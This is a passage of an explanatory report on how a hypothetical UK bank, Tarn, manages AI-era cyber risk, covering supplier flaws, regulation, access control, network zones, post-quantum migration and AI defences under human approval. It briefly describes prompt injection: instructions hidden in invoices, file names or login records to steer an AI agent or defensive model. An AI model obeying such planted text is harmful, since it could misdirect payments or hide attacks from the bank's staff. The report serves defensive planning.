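The first reason is weaker now, because every report made by 22 May was more than five months old by 2 November. Even if all 629 patches were for those early reports, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of the flaws. Undercounting may explain some of the unfixed flaws, but overload probably explains many more. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

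A small open-source project can struggle to keep up with reports of flaws. Suppose two volunteers maintain a library, with ten hours a week between them, and receive 30 reports. If each flaw takes six hours to understand, fix and test, they need 18 weeks, assuming no more reports arrive and neither volunteer takes time off. An AI company can find another 30 flaws in far less time.

Organisations that own their code can fix vulnerabilities faster. Anthropic says that in three weeks its business customers used another of its models to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, mostly in their own software. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament that two UK government pilots used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 18 departments. AI can therefore help fix vulnerabilities as well as find them. But somebody still has to decide whether a proposed fix is safe,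 and an open-source library may have only one person with the knowledge and authority to do so.

A maintainer's patch protects Tarn only once the supplier has built the new version of the library into its product, tested it and released an update, and Tarn has installed that update. Meanwhile, attackers can study the public patch, so a fix can temporarily increase the risk to banks whose suppliers are slow to release updates.

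Vulnerable software is sometimes outside the bank. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a library that billions of devices use to secure their connections, and built an exploit that could forge the certificates that prove a website's identity. An attacker could have used it to run a convincing copy of a bank's website. Tarn might have lost its customers' trust and some of their money, even though it didn't own the affected devices and couldn't patch them.

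### One library in 18 suppliers' products

Suppose researchers disclose a critical flaw in a free library that unpacks compressed files. An attacker who sends a specially made file can run commands on any server that opens it. Tarn has SBOMs for 80 of its 120 suppliers, and staff search them and find the library in products from 13 suppliers. They ask the other 40 suppliers and find five more, for a total of 18.

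According to the register, six of the 18 suppliers support important business services, so Tarn deals with those first and wants patches from them within seven days. It still has to deal with the other 12. One makes the program that HR uses to open job applicants' CVs, which come from strangers on the internet, so Tarn blocks compressed files there and waits for the normal patch.

Four of the six important suppliers deliver in time. The maker of the payroll-file program needs three weeks. The company that screens Tarn's payments for fraud needs five, because it has to replace an older part of its system before the new library will work. Tarn compares three options for each:

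| Option | Payroll-file program, on Tarn's servers | Fraud screening, on the supplier's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Disconnect it from the internet; 400 businesses lose their usual way to send wages | Cut the connection; staff check 1,800 risky payments a day by hand |
| Temporary control | Refuse compressed files, and accept connections only from those businesses | Send less customer data, accept only a risk score in return, and have the supplier refuse compressed files |
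| Switching supplier | Five months | Four months |

**Isolation** gives the strongest protection for the payroll program. Tarn could disconnect it for a quiet weekend with little harm, but not in the last week of the month, when most of the 400 businesses pay their staff. Disconnecting the fraud-screening company stops an intruder there from reaching Tarn, but doesn't protect the customer data the company already holds. Tarn's staff would then have to check 1,800 payments a day. At four minutes each, that takes 120 hours, or 15 people working full time, which Tarn can manage for a weekend but not for five weeks.

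**A temporary control** keeps both services running. The payroll program works with uncompressed files, so Tarn only has to tell 400 businesses to change a setting, though some will get it wrong and call the help desk. Tarn would still be exposed to compressed files disguised as something else, and to an attacker who has already broken into one of the 400. Tarn has much less control over the fraud-screening company. It can limit what it sends and accepts, but only the company can stop opening compressed files from its other customers. Tarn should ask the company to confirm in writing that it has stopped, and would have more influence if it asked together with the other banks that use the service.

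**Switching supplier** is too slow for this flaw, because the replacement would arrive more than four months after the payroll program's patch. A rushed move could also cause an outage, and the new supplier might use the same library. Switching makes more sense when a supplier has a poor record. If the fraud-screening company has missed two patch deadlines in a year, Tarn can look for a better one before the contract ends, or pay a second company to stand by.

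Tarn chooses temporary controls for both and prepares to isolate either system. The chief technology officer will disconnect the payroll program if the filter fails a test or attackers find a way around it. Tarn will isolate fraud screening at any sign of an intruder at the supplier. It rehearses the manual checks for one morning, because the 15 people who would do them come from other teams.

Without the SBOMs and the register, Tarn might still have been writing to suppliers on the day its patches were due. Even with them, Tarn could not make the fraud-screening company work faster.

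### Providers that many firms share

Some suppliers are so large and serve so many firms that a single bank can do little about a failure. Tarn could pay for space with a second cloud provider, but it can't inspect the first one's data centres or make it redesign a weak system. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* reports that a cloud outage in October 2025 affected many financial firms at once. The FPC's scenarios include an attack that causes the same kind of failure.

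The UK addresses this through its critical third parties regime, which Parliament created in 2023. According to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*, HM Treasury can designate a provider if it thinks a failure in the provider's services to financial firms could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Bank, the PRA and the FCA then jointly oversee those services. They can demand information from the provider, assess how well it would cope with disruption, and make and enforce rules for it.

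The rules took effect on 1 January 2025 but applied to nobody for the first 18 months. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* announced the first designations, which came into force on 13 July 2026. They cover four companies, which belong to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

The regulators are still working out who should pay for the oversight. On 24 November they asked for views on the principles for charging, what to base fees on, and how to structure and calculate them. Replies are due by 19 January 2027. Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026) reports that the regulators also want data on providers' income from these services, including data from companies that expect to be designated later. This suggests they may tie fees to that income. Providers could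 pass the cost on to banks, though for a bank of Tarn's size the increase would probably be small.

The regime gives Tarn limited help. According to the FCA, one of its aims is to get designated providers to share information with firms in good time, which Tarn could hardly demand on its own. But the oversight covers only those of a provider's services that matter to the whole financial system. Designation does not mean that a regulator has approved the provider, and firms remain responsible for their own third-party risks, so the Bank of England's oversight of Microsoft would not excuse Tarn from doing its own checks.

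Four cloud and technology companies are also a small part of the supply chain. The fraud-screening company may serve thirty banks without being designated, and the Treasury cannot usefully designate an open-source library that two volunteers maintain.

No company on the list is there mainly as an AI developer, though Google and Microsoft both supply AI. The Bank and the FCA found that third-party AI already reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms (Wraight, 2026). Parliament's Treasury Committee welcomed the first designations but said the government may need to consider specific AI firms as use of their products grows, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The Treasury can add providers at any time, and the law sets no limit on the number.

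### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

A managed service provider runs other organisations' IT. It may hold administrator passwords for hundreds of customers, so an attacker who breaks into one provider can reach all of its customers. The UK's existing cyber security regulations cover sectors such as energy, health and transport, as well as some digital services. A minister told MPs that these regulations had "fallen out of date", according to Westminster Brief.

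The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend the regulations to data centres and to medium-sized and large managed service providers. Under the proposed duties described in Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), a provider would have to send a first notification within 24 hours of becoming aware of a qualifying incident and a fuller report within 72 hours, with copies to the NCSC. It would then have to identify the customers likely to have been harmed and tell them what had happened. It would also have to report significant security breaches that had not yet interrupted a service.

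These deadlines would be too long for Tarn, whose tolerance for a payments outage is 12 hours. A provider could take three days to send its full report and only then begin to contact customers. The bank would still need a contract term requiring the provider to call within hours.

Ministers have added to the Bill since it reached the House of Lords. *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure* (Townsend, 2026) reports late amendments that would let them restrict risky technology suppliers. On 19 October the government proposed another to help it learn how cyber incidents involving AI happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Secondary legislation would set out the details. In November a House of Lords committee said the Bill would not bring in the security standards the country needs,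 according to *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026).

The government introduced the Bill in November 2025, and it passed its third reading in the House of Commons on 16 June 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). MPs considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords are due to examine the Commons' response on 7 December. The Bill was therefore not yet law in early December 2026. ComplianceHub (2026), a compliance website, expects its main duties to take effect only around 2028, after further regulations. A one- or two-year supplier contract that Tarn signs now will probably expire before then.

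## Limiting what an attacker can reach

The fraud-screening company needed five weeks to remove its flaw, and an attacker could have used it at any point in that time. Tarn therefore has to assume that somebody will eventually get in, whether through a supplier, an unpatched server or a stolen password. The damage then depends on what the intruder can reach. In the statement, the authorities name three controls for limiting that reach (access management, network security and data protection) and leave the details to firms.

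All three controls used to work partly by wasting attackers' time. Criminals who had to try hundreds of passwords or search a badly organised file server often gave up and looked for an easier target. A model like GPT-6.2 Astra can keep trying all night for little money, so controls that only make an attack tedious are less effective than they were. Removing access altogether still works, because an attacker can't use a permission that doesn't exist, however long the model searches.

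### Access management

Access management means deciding who can log in to each system and what they can do there. It starts with strong authentication, because people reuse passwords, and criminals trade lists of stolen ones and use programs to try them by the million. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. In the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025), a review of simulated attacks on financial firms, the NCSC recommends MFA for all users.

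Some kinds of MFA are much stronger than others. If an employee types a six-digit code into a fake login page, the attacker can enter it on the real page within seconds. A hardware key or passkey responds only to the real site's address, so the fake page gets nothing useful. An attacker can still bypass the key or passkey by phoning the IT help desk. The NCSC gives the example of Scattered Spider, a criminal group of native English speakers who persuaded help desks to reset passwords and MFA. Tarn's help desk now calls employees back on the number in their staff records, because AI can imitate a voice.

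**Least privilege** means giving each account only the access its owner needs. In practice, access accumulates. An employee who moves from the mortgage team to payments and then to fraud may keep the permissions of all three jobs, because people rarely report having more access than they need.

**Administrator accounts** are the most dangerous for an attacker to take over because they can create users and switch off security software. Tarn's engineers have an ordinary account for email and a separate administrator account that works only from a dedicated computer. The administrator account has no special powers until a colleague approves a request, and the approval lasts two hours. The NCSC advises firms to review the list of privileged users once or twice a year. That catches forgotten accounts, but someone who changes jobs in January could keep their powers until the summer, so Tarn also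 removes those powers automatically when HR records a move.

**Software accounts** let one program log in to another. They can't use ordinary MFA because no person is there to confirm the login. Their passwords often stay unchanged in a settings file for years because engineers worry that changing them will break something. Tarn can keep these passwords in a secure store that replaces them every few hours, and let each account log in only from the server where its program runs.

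**AI agents**, which are AI models that can take actions such as sending email, need accounts too. Suppose Tarn's finance team uses an agent to match invoices to orders. Letting it use an employee's login is easiest, but then it can do everything that employee can, and the records won't show which of them did what. A fraudster could also hide instructions in an invoice, and the agent might follow them. Tarn gives the agent its own account, which can read invoices and draft payments but can't approve payments or change a supplier's bank details. A person approves each payment, so a fraudster would have to deceive that person as well as the agent.

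### Network security

A system that nobody can reach from the internet is much harder to attack from outside. Tarn has 60 machines that face the internet. Staff check whether anyone outside the bank needs each one and find nine that nobody outside needs, including two login pages for administrators and an old file-transfer server. They switch off four and move the other five behind the gateway that staff use for remote work. Outsiders can now reach 51 machines, but the gateway has become a more valuable target, so Tarn has to patch it within hours.

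Outgoing connections matter too. A frontier model is far too large to run on a hacked payroll server, so it normally runs on computers elsewhere and sends commands to the server over the internet. If the server can contact only the three addresses it needs, an attacker who gets in may be unable to control it. Attackers can sometimes route their commands through one of those addresses, so Tarn still needs to inspect the traffic.

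The other part of network security is dividing the network into zones, with filters between them that block every connection not on an approved list. An attacker finds the password of a monitoring program's account, which works on 600 of Tarn's 1,000 servers. If Tarn's network is undivided, the attacker can log in to all 600.

Tarn then divides the servers into ten zones of 100 and lets the account into only two. If the account works on every server in those two zones, the attacker can reach 200 servers, a third as many as before. That figure holds only if the filters have no gaps and the attacker gains nothing more powerful than this account.

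| Situation | Servers the attacker reaches |
|---|---|
| Undivided network | 600 |
| Ten zones, two open to the account | 200 |
| The same, with a forgotten path into a third zone | Up to 300 |
| The same, but the attacker takes over the login system | Up to 1,000 |
| Ten zones, and the account works only on the 40 servers it needs | 40 |

Forgotten paths are common. An engineer may open one for a weekend project and never close it, or a backup program may need to connect to every zone. A model that tests every connection is good at finding these paths, so Tarn should run the same search itself.

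The login system is a bigger problem. Every server has to contact it to check passwords, so the filters let that traffic through. An attacker who controls it can create accounts that every server trusts, and can often change the servers' settings. AISI gave its models a goal of this kind in the Zero Energy test. Tarn should therefore put the login system in its own zone, which only a few administrators can enter.

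The count also gives every server equal weight, although losing 200 that include the ledger would be far worse than losing 600 that run meeting-room screens. It leaves out software flaws too, even though an attacker with a working exploit may not need an account.

Zones also give defenders more chances to notice an attack, provided someone is watching. Suppose an attack takes eight steps and Tarn has a 10% chance of spotting each one. Tarn would notice 57% of attacks before they finish, or 81% if zones double the number of steps to 16. The real gain is probably smaller, because an attacker who has learned to avoid one alarm can often avoid similar ones.

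Dividing a working network can cause an outage. If the list of approved connections leaves out the one used for month-end salary payments, those payments fail. Tarn records its traffic for two months before it writes the list, then runs the filters for another month in which they raise alerts but don't block traffic. It will still miss jobs that run once a year, so engineers need a quick way to allow a blocked connection.

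### Data protection

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A thief who copies Tarn's encrypted customer database without the key has nothing to sell. If Tarn keeps the key on the same server as the database, the thief can copy both. Encryption also does little against an intruder who has taken over the account of an employee allowed to read the records, because the system decrypts them for whoever is using that account.

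Tarn can limit what an attacker could steal by deleting records it no longer has to keep. The bank has 1.5 million customers and also holds records on 800,000 former ones. UK money-laundering rules require it to keep identity checks for five years after a customer leaves, but 300,000 of the former customers left more than five years ago. If no other rule requires Tarn to keep their files, deleting them would remove 13% of the people in its records. The hard part is finding the other copies, in test systems and in spreadsheets emailed between colleagues.

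Backups need protection from anyone who has stolen an administrator's password. Tarn's earlier test showed that an attacker with one such password could delete both the ledger and its copies. The bank now keeps the copies in a separate zone with its own login system, and nobody, including administrators, can change or delete a copy for 30 days. An attacker who takes over the main login system gains no access to that zone, so Tarn can still restore the ledger from the copies.

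### How the regulators' tests work

The best public evidence on whether firms have these controls comes from CBEST, a programme of simulated attacks. The regulators have used it since 2014 to test firms that matter to the whole financial system, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*. A similar programme for a wider range of firms, STAR-FS, followed in 2024. The Bank of England's *STAR-FS Implementation Guide* (2024) states that the regulators encourage firms to consider it as part of their testing.

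Tarn is too small for CBEST, so it commissions a STAR-FS test. MDSec, a security testing company, describes how these tests begin. A small control group inside the bank decides what to test. Tarn's group chooses payments and keeps the test secret from the security team, whose reactions are part of it. Threat intelligence specialists then work out who might attack Tarn and how, and write realistic scenarios, including one in which criminals get in through a supplier.

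Testers act out each scenario against Tarn's real systems, within limits meant to keep payments running. The bank then has to plan how to fix what they found. The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* (2022) sets out the same sequence of scoping, intelligence and attack for CBEST.

Unlike AISI's ranges, these tests involve a real firm and its security team, but they have mostly shown what human attackers can do. The banking trade body UK Finance (2026) reported in July that the Bank was considering AI scenarios for both programmes, emphasising attacks that disrupt several firms at once and leave less time to respond.

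### What the testers exploited

The most recent published findings cover 13 CBEST assessments in 2025. The testers succeeded mainly through ordinary weaknesses:

| Area | What testers exploited | Advice from the regulators or the NCSC |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords | Weak passwords, and passwords in spreadsheets or open shared folders | MFA, and a secure store for passwords |
| Permissions | Too much access, especially for administrator and software accounts | Least privilege, and regular reviews of privileged users |
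| Network | Poor separation between critical systems, or between development and live systems | Separate zones, each with its own controls |
| Upkeep | Unpatched systems and inconsistent settings | Prompt patching, and lists of the only programs allowed to run |
| Stored data | Weak encryption of sensitive data and privileged logins | Strong encryption |
| Staff | Phishing, and help desks that barely checked who was calling | Training that fits each role |

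Testers also evaded detection where alarms were poorly tuned or nobody inspected network traffic. The regulators reported the most significant findings but not how many firms had each one, so the results can't show which control fails most often. The findings also don't cover surplus data or backups, although a firm could easily be weak on both.

The Bank of England counted 469 successful tactics across the 13 assessments, an average of 36 per assessment. Better controls might have delayed the testers at each of these points. The most common scenarios involved a compromised supplier, deception of staff or a malicious insider. In all three, the attacker may start with a valid login, which is one reason to limit what each login can access.

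### Underinvestment and exposure

The CBEST findings support part of the authorities' warning that firms that had underinvested in the fundamentals were likely to become increasingly exposed. An AI model can easily find a password in a shared folder or an open path between two network zones, and an attacker can use it to search hundreds of firms for such weaknesses with little effort.

The findings are much less informative about investment. They contain no spending figures, and the firms tested under CBEST are among the most important in the country, so they are unlikely to have the smallest security budgets. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* notes that weak patching and identity controls persist even in some of the world's most heavily regulated institutions. A bank can spend heavily on security products and still have a software account that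 works on 600 servers, so "neglected" would probably have been a better word than "underinvested".

"Progressively" is a forecast, and one year's findings can't confirm it. Firms that have done the basics well may be getting more exposed too, because in the Zero Energy result models broke into a network with many of the recommended controls. These firms still have more time to respond than a firm that keeps passwords in a spreadsheet, which may have only minutes. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed more than 15 hours to break in, which gives a bank with someone on watch substantial time to respond.

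### The encryption warnings of late 2026

Encryption and digital signatures depend on mathematical problems that nobody can solve in a useful amount of time. Security agencies have long expected quantum computers, which are still in development, to solve some of these problems eventually. So they want organisations to move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses problems that should also be hard for quantum computers. AI raised doubts about both the old and new methods within a week at the end of 2026.

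On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on mathematical advances made with the help of AI, one of which described a theoretical quantum attack on the new methods. The NCSC concluded that the attack would need too much computing power to be a practical threat. The next day the PRA's chief executive, Katharine Braddick, told Parliament's Treasury Committee that regulators were concerned, according to Business Quarter's *Regulators urge banks to prepare for encryption risks* (2026). She urged banks and insurers to have contingency plans in case weaknesses emerged in the cryptography they use.

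A separate problem became public on 2 December, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography in use. Martin's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse of the NCSC confirmed a day later that the discovery was new and valid. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms but saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. The Prime Minister's office called the danger serious but neither imminent nor pervasive, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026).

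On 5 December, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) disclosed that each company had found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They too named no algorithms, and are keeping their methods secret. They said the weaknesses do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, and that both companies will finish moving to those standards in the first half of 2027.

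Braddick's call therefore came after research on the replacement methods and before the disclosure, but it suits both problems. A bank that rushes to replace every old algorithm with a single new one could have to repeat the work if someone finds a flaw in it. The NCSC wants organisations to have "cryptographic agility", the ability to change algorithms without redesigning their systems each time.

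Clancy (2026), in *Bank of England warns UK firms to act now on quantum security*, reported on 30 November that the Bank had already stressed speed at an industry roundtable. At a private meeting on 2 December, the Bank urged lenders to adopt post-quantum cryptography as quickly as possible, according to two people who described the meeting to Reuters. Business Quarter's *Bank presses lenders to accelerate encryption upgrades* (2026) relays their account and adds that the FPC wants systemically important firms to move faster than the NCSC's general timetable.

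Nobody announced a new deadline. The NCSC's timetable remains:

- **By 2028:** find out where the organisation uses cryptography, and plan the move.
- **By the end of 2030:** move the highest-priority systems.
- **By 2035:** finish the rest.

Business Quarter puts the middle date at the end of 2031, but it also reports that the NCSC wants priority work done before January 2031, which agrees with Martin's date. Whitehouse told journalists that the dates aren't optional, although some organisations had treated them as if they were.

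About 70% of UK internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, according to Whitehouse, and people with up-to-date devices will get it automatically. A bank has more to do. Tarn signs its payment files digitally so that the payment system can verify they are genuine. Anyone who could forge the signature could send false payments. Tarn can't change the signing method alone, because the payment system has to accept the new one. Its contingency plan is to send files over a private line, confirm the totals by phone and delay less urgent payments until both sides can switch.

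Tarn also has to decide which connections to move first. An attacker can record encrypted traffic now and keep it until someone can break the encryption, so moving a connection in 2030 won't protect what it carried in 2026. Tarn starts with the connections that carry passport scans and mortgage files, which will still be useful to a fraudster in ten years, and later moves the one that sends exchange rates to its branches.

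## Using automated and AI-enabled defences

In the version of the statement on the FCA's website, the authorities say firms "should consider" automated and AI-enabled defences that "operate at comparable speed to AI-driven attacks". Separate zones and tight permissions slow an intruder down and set off more alarms, but they help only if a person or an automated system responds in time. If an alarm goes off at Tarn Bank at 11 p.m. and nobody reads it until 8 a.m., the attacker has nine more hours.

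The authorities don't say what speed would be comparable. A single step of an attack can take seconds, but the whole attack may take hours. Tarn has to interrupt it before the intruder reaches something important, though it doesn't have to be faster than a model at every step. For some alarms, a person can respond quickly enough.

Automated defences can use fixed rules instead of AI. A rule that disconnects any laptop encrypting more than 100 files a minute works the same way every time, so staff can test it thoroughly. A frontier AI model may detect an attack that nobody wrote a rule for, but it is less predictable. Tarn can use a model to assess what is happening and fixed rules to limit what the model can do about it.

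### The main uses

*When machines attack* (Yong, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, says frontier AI could help defenders find vulnerabilities, detect threats and respond to incidents faster. A bank could use it for all three.

**Code review** means searching a program's source code for mistakes. Older scanners mostly look for known bad patterns. A frontier model can also infer what a program is supposed to do, so it may detect a flaw that lets an employee approve their own payment. Tarn can run the review before it releases the program, when a mistake is easy to fix and no customer depends on the code.

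**Alert triage** means deciding which alerts to investigate. Suppose Tarn's monitoring software raises 2,000 alerts a day and its analysts have time to investigate 200. Most alerts have harmless causes, such as an employee logging in from a holiday flat. A model can check each employee's usual logins and recent activity, then move the most suspicious alerts to the top of the list.

**Automatic isolation** means cutting a machine off from the network, or locking an account, as soon as it shows signs of an intruder. The security team can usually still reach an isolated laptop to investigate and reconnect it.

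### 239 findings and 40 real flaws

A code-review tool can be quite accurate and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose Tarn uses one to check 10,000 components (pieces of code small enough to examine separately), 50 of which have a flaw. The tool catches 80% of the flawed components and wrongly flags 2% of the others.

It therefore finds 40 real flaws and misses 10. It also raises false alarms on 2% of the 9,950 sound components, which is 199. Tarn's engineers have 239 findings to check, and only one in six is real. At half an hour per finding, they need about 120 hours, or more than three weeks of one person's time, before they fix anything.

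A stronger model that caught 90% of the flaws would find five more and add two and a half hours of checking. Halving the false alarms would save about 50 hours. Tarn needs both improvements, but if its engineers are already overloaded, fewer false alarms may help more.

According to Financial News, the regulators also warn in the November 2026 AI practices that advanced AI systems are "non-deterministic" and can produce different results when they repeat an assessment, so firms need to validate the output. If a tool has an 80% chance of catching each of 50 flaws, two runs on identical code could easily find 37 and 43. A manager who reported the difference as a change in the bank's security would be mistaken, because it arose by chance.

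Tarn can make some use of this variation by running the tool twice. It can also have another program check each reported flaw by trying to trigger it in a test copy. Suppose this check confirms 90% of the real flaws and wrongly confirms 10% of the false alarms. The table compares the results, assuming that mistakes in one run or check are unrelated to mistakes in another.

| Method | Real flaws found | False alarms | Hours of human checking | Flaws missed |
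|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 40 | 199 | 120 | 10 |
| Two runs, keeping anything that either run flags | 48 | 394 | 221 | 2 |
| Two runs, keeping only what both flag | 32 | 4 | 18 | 18 |
| One run, then an attempt to trigger each flaw | 36 | 20 | 28 | 14 |

Tarn might accept 221 hours of checking to miss only two flaws in the payment-approval program, but 18 hours is plenty for the program that books meeting rooms. In practice, two runs of the same model often make the same mistake, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than the table suggests, and a second run finds fewer new flaws.

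Outside this invented example, a firm would not know in advance how many flaws its code has. Tarn can estimate the share its tool catches by planting 20 known flaws in a copy of its code and counting how many the tool finds. Tarn should repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model.

### What a harness adds

Most of the improvements in the table come from changing the process around the model. The Bank of England's *Frontier AI* (2026), an article published on 2 September, uses the term "harness" for the tools, workflows, controls, data and operating environments around a frontier AI model. For code review, Tarn's harness might look like this:

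- **Data:** the source code, the design of the network and the map of important business services. Tarn leaves out customer records, passwords and encryption keys.
- **Tools:** a program that lets the model search the code, and another that lets it run tests.
- **Workflow:** one AI agent looks for flaws in logins, a second looks for flaws in payment rules, and a third tries to disprove what they find. An engineer checks the findings that survive, and the harness sends confirmed flaws to the team that owns the code.
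- **Controls:** only four named employees can start a review. The harness records everything the agents do and stops them if they try to leave the code they are meant to examine.
- **Operating environment:** a sealed copy of the software with no connection to the live bank.

Without a harness, Tarn could paste code into a chat window and get a long list of possible flaws. The model would have no information showing that one program handles salaries and another prints visitor badges. It couldn't test whether the flaws were real, and somebody would have to work out which team should fix each one. Firms told the FCA that models without this support could generate many findings that were technically possible but hard to validate, rank or act on.

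The Bank says in the article that access to a powerful model "does not automatically create an effective cyber defence capability". The regulators use almost the same words in the November 2026 AI practices. Firms in the FCA's review said the value they got from frontier AI depended less on the model than on the environment around it.

These three documents are weaker evidence than they may seem, because they probably draw on some of the same firms. The Bank based its article on discussions in a forum that the FCA also belongs to, and neither authority published measurements comparing harnesses. The model matters too, as the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's hardest range showed. A harness can filter out a weak model's mistakes, but it can do little about flaws the model doesn't recognise.

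#### Buying or building one

Firms can buy a harness from an AI company, hire someone to run one, use open-source parts or write their own. The Bank found that none of these options is a complete solution. A harness from the company that makes the model may fit that model well but be harder to inspect or adapt to a bank's systems. Internal and open-source tools give a firm more freedom, as long as it has engineers to maintain them.

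A bank of Tarn's size should probably buy most of its harness. It can keep its network map, planted flaws and record of past findings in its own systems, so it can try a different model later. The Bank of England describes a more elaborate version, in which an extra layer of software sends each task to whichever model or tool does it best. One tool might find flaws and another check them. The layer makes it easier to change supplier, but it is also one more program to maintain and protect.

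Deciding how much to tell the model is harder. It will find more useful flaws if Tarn gives it source code and a diagram of the firm's defences, but those documents would also help an attacker. Tarn can start with the website's code, which outsiders already probe every day, and withhold the payment-approval program's code until it has checked how the supplier stores data.

The Bank also reports that firms generally see direct use on live networks as riskier, particularly if the model's cyber safeguards have been removed. Those safeguards can block legitimate work, because a tester's request to exploit a flaw looks much like an attacker's. If Tarn gets permission to use a model without them, its own harness has to provide more of the protection. An attacker who took over that harness would have a capable hacking tool and information about the bank's systems.

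### Actions that need a person's approval

Human approval for higher-risk actions is one of the limits that firms described to the FCA, which doesn't define "higher-risk". Tarn asks how much harm a mistaken action could do, how quickly staff could reverse it and how much an attacker would gain while waiting for an answer. It arrives at these rules:

| Action | Worst likely result of a mistake | Approval |
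|---|---|---|
| Search a sealed copy of the code | Engineers waste time on false alarms | None |
| Rank alerts | A real attack waits near the bottom of the list | None, but analysts check a random sample every day |
| Close alerts | A real attack disappears from view | Only for types of alert that staff have approved in advance |
| Isolate one staff laptop | One employee can't work for an hour | None, with a human review afterwards |
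| Lock an employee's account | Someone loses access during an emergency | None, except for a few emergency accounts |
| Lock a software account | An overnight payment job fails | On-call engineer |
| Disconnect the payments gateway | Payments stop | On-call engineer |
| Change live code | An outage or a new vulnerability | Engineer who has reviewed and tested the change |

Letting the tool close alerts can be more dangerous than letting it disconnect laptops, because an employee with a disconnected laptop phones the help desk within minutes, but nobody phones about a wrongly closed alert. An attacker may also plant instructions in a file name or login record to make the model treat the activity as harmless, so Tarn lets the model read such text but doesn't let it close an alert on that basis alone.

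### Human oversight

In the November 2026 AI practices, the regulators say human oversight must be "meaningful, risk-based and capable of changing outcomes", according to Financial News. Having a person click "approve" does not necessarily meet this standard.

Suppose a Tarn analyst has to approve 300 recommendations in a seven-and-a-half-hour shift. That leaves 90 seconds for each, with no breaks. If the tool was right the last 50 times, the analyst will be tempted to approve the next recommendation without reading it. Psychologists call this tendency to trust a computer too readily "automation bias". It often gets worse as the tool improves, because mistakes become so rare that people stop expecting them.

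Tarn lets the tool handle the low-risk cases and sends the analyst 30 cases a shift, which leaves 15 minutes for each. The screen shows the evidence before the recommendation so that the analyst can form an opinion first. The analyst can also overrule the tool without calling a manager, even if the tool recommends disconnecting something that the analyst thinks should stay online.

Managers can check whether the oversight works by occasionally adding a recommendation they know is wrong. If analysts approve eight out of ten of these, the bank has a serious problem. The rate at which analysts overrule the tool is less informative, since a low rate may mean either that the tool is good or that nobody is paying attention.

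Specialists catch errors, and firms told the FCA that they also rely on them to assess whether a finding is relevant and what to fix first. For example, a model may correctly find a flaw in a program that Tarn plans to switch off on Friday, and a person who knows about the plan can save colleagues the work of fixing it.

Oversight also needs a kill switch, a control that stops an automated system immediately. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) reported in July that the Bank was looking at them for trading. A kill switch for a trading program stops it making new trades, but if Tarn switches off a defensive tool completely, it may also lose sight of an attack in progress.

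Tarn's switch therefore stops the tool from acting but leaves its alarms on. Two on-call managers can use the switch from a system the tool cannot lock them out of. It does not reconnect machines the tool has already isolated, so Tarn keeps a separate list of them and practises reconnecting them.

### When the defence stops the service

The argument for automatic action is strongest at night. Suppose an intruder takes over another machine every ten minutes, and the on-call engineer needs 40 minutes to wake up, log in and understand the alert. By then the intruder has four more machines. A tool that isolates the first machine within a minute might stop the attack there, though one employee would be unable to use their laptop.

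Mistakenly disconnecting Tarn's payments gateway does far more harm. Suppose the tool raises 20 alarms about the gateway in a year, one of which is a real attack, and each disconnection stops payments for an hour while staff investigate. If the tool disconnects the gateway by itself, the 19 false alarms cause 19 hours of unnecessary outage.

If an engineer checks first, payments keep running during false alarms, but the real attacker gets another 30 minutes. If that raises the chance of a 15-hour outage from 10% to 60%, the delay adds an average of 7.5 hours of outage (50% of 15). If Tarn counts only hours, it should have the engineer check first.

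If better filtering cut the false alarms from 19 to five, automatic disconnection would cause five unnecessary hours of downtime and become the better choice. As with the urgent patch, Tarn might reasonably switch sooner than a comparison of hours alone would justify, because only the 15-hour outage would exceed its tolerance. But anyone who learns how the automatic rule works could set off the alarm on purpose and make the bank stop its own payments.

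Tarn can keep some of the speed of automated defence with less risk. The tool could block one suspicious connection to the gateway and leave the others open. Tarn also lets it isolate up to 20 laptops an hour without approval. Above that limit, it has to alert a person, who will find either a fast-moving attack or a fault in the tool. The limit will slow the response to a real attack, so the engineer needs to be able to raise it with one command.

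Before any of this, Tarn runs the tool for two months in a mode that only records the actions it would have taken. Staff find that it would have isolated the payroll server on the last working day of each month, because paying thousands of people at once looked like an attack.

AI can cause the same problem by speeding up repairs. The governor of the Bank of England warned Dame Meg Hillier, who chairs Parliament's Treasury Committee, that faster patching may persist and could create its own risks if testing and recovery can't keep pace.

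A mistake can also affect more than one bank. The regulators say in the November 2026 AI practices that AI-related cyber risks could threaten financial stability if they affect resources that many firms share. If thirty banks use the same defensive tool and an update makes it classify normal payday payments as an attack, all thirty could disconnect their payment servers on the same morning. Each bank's limit on automatic action would then help protect the others.

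### Access to the strongest models

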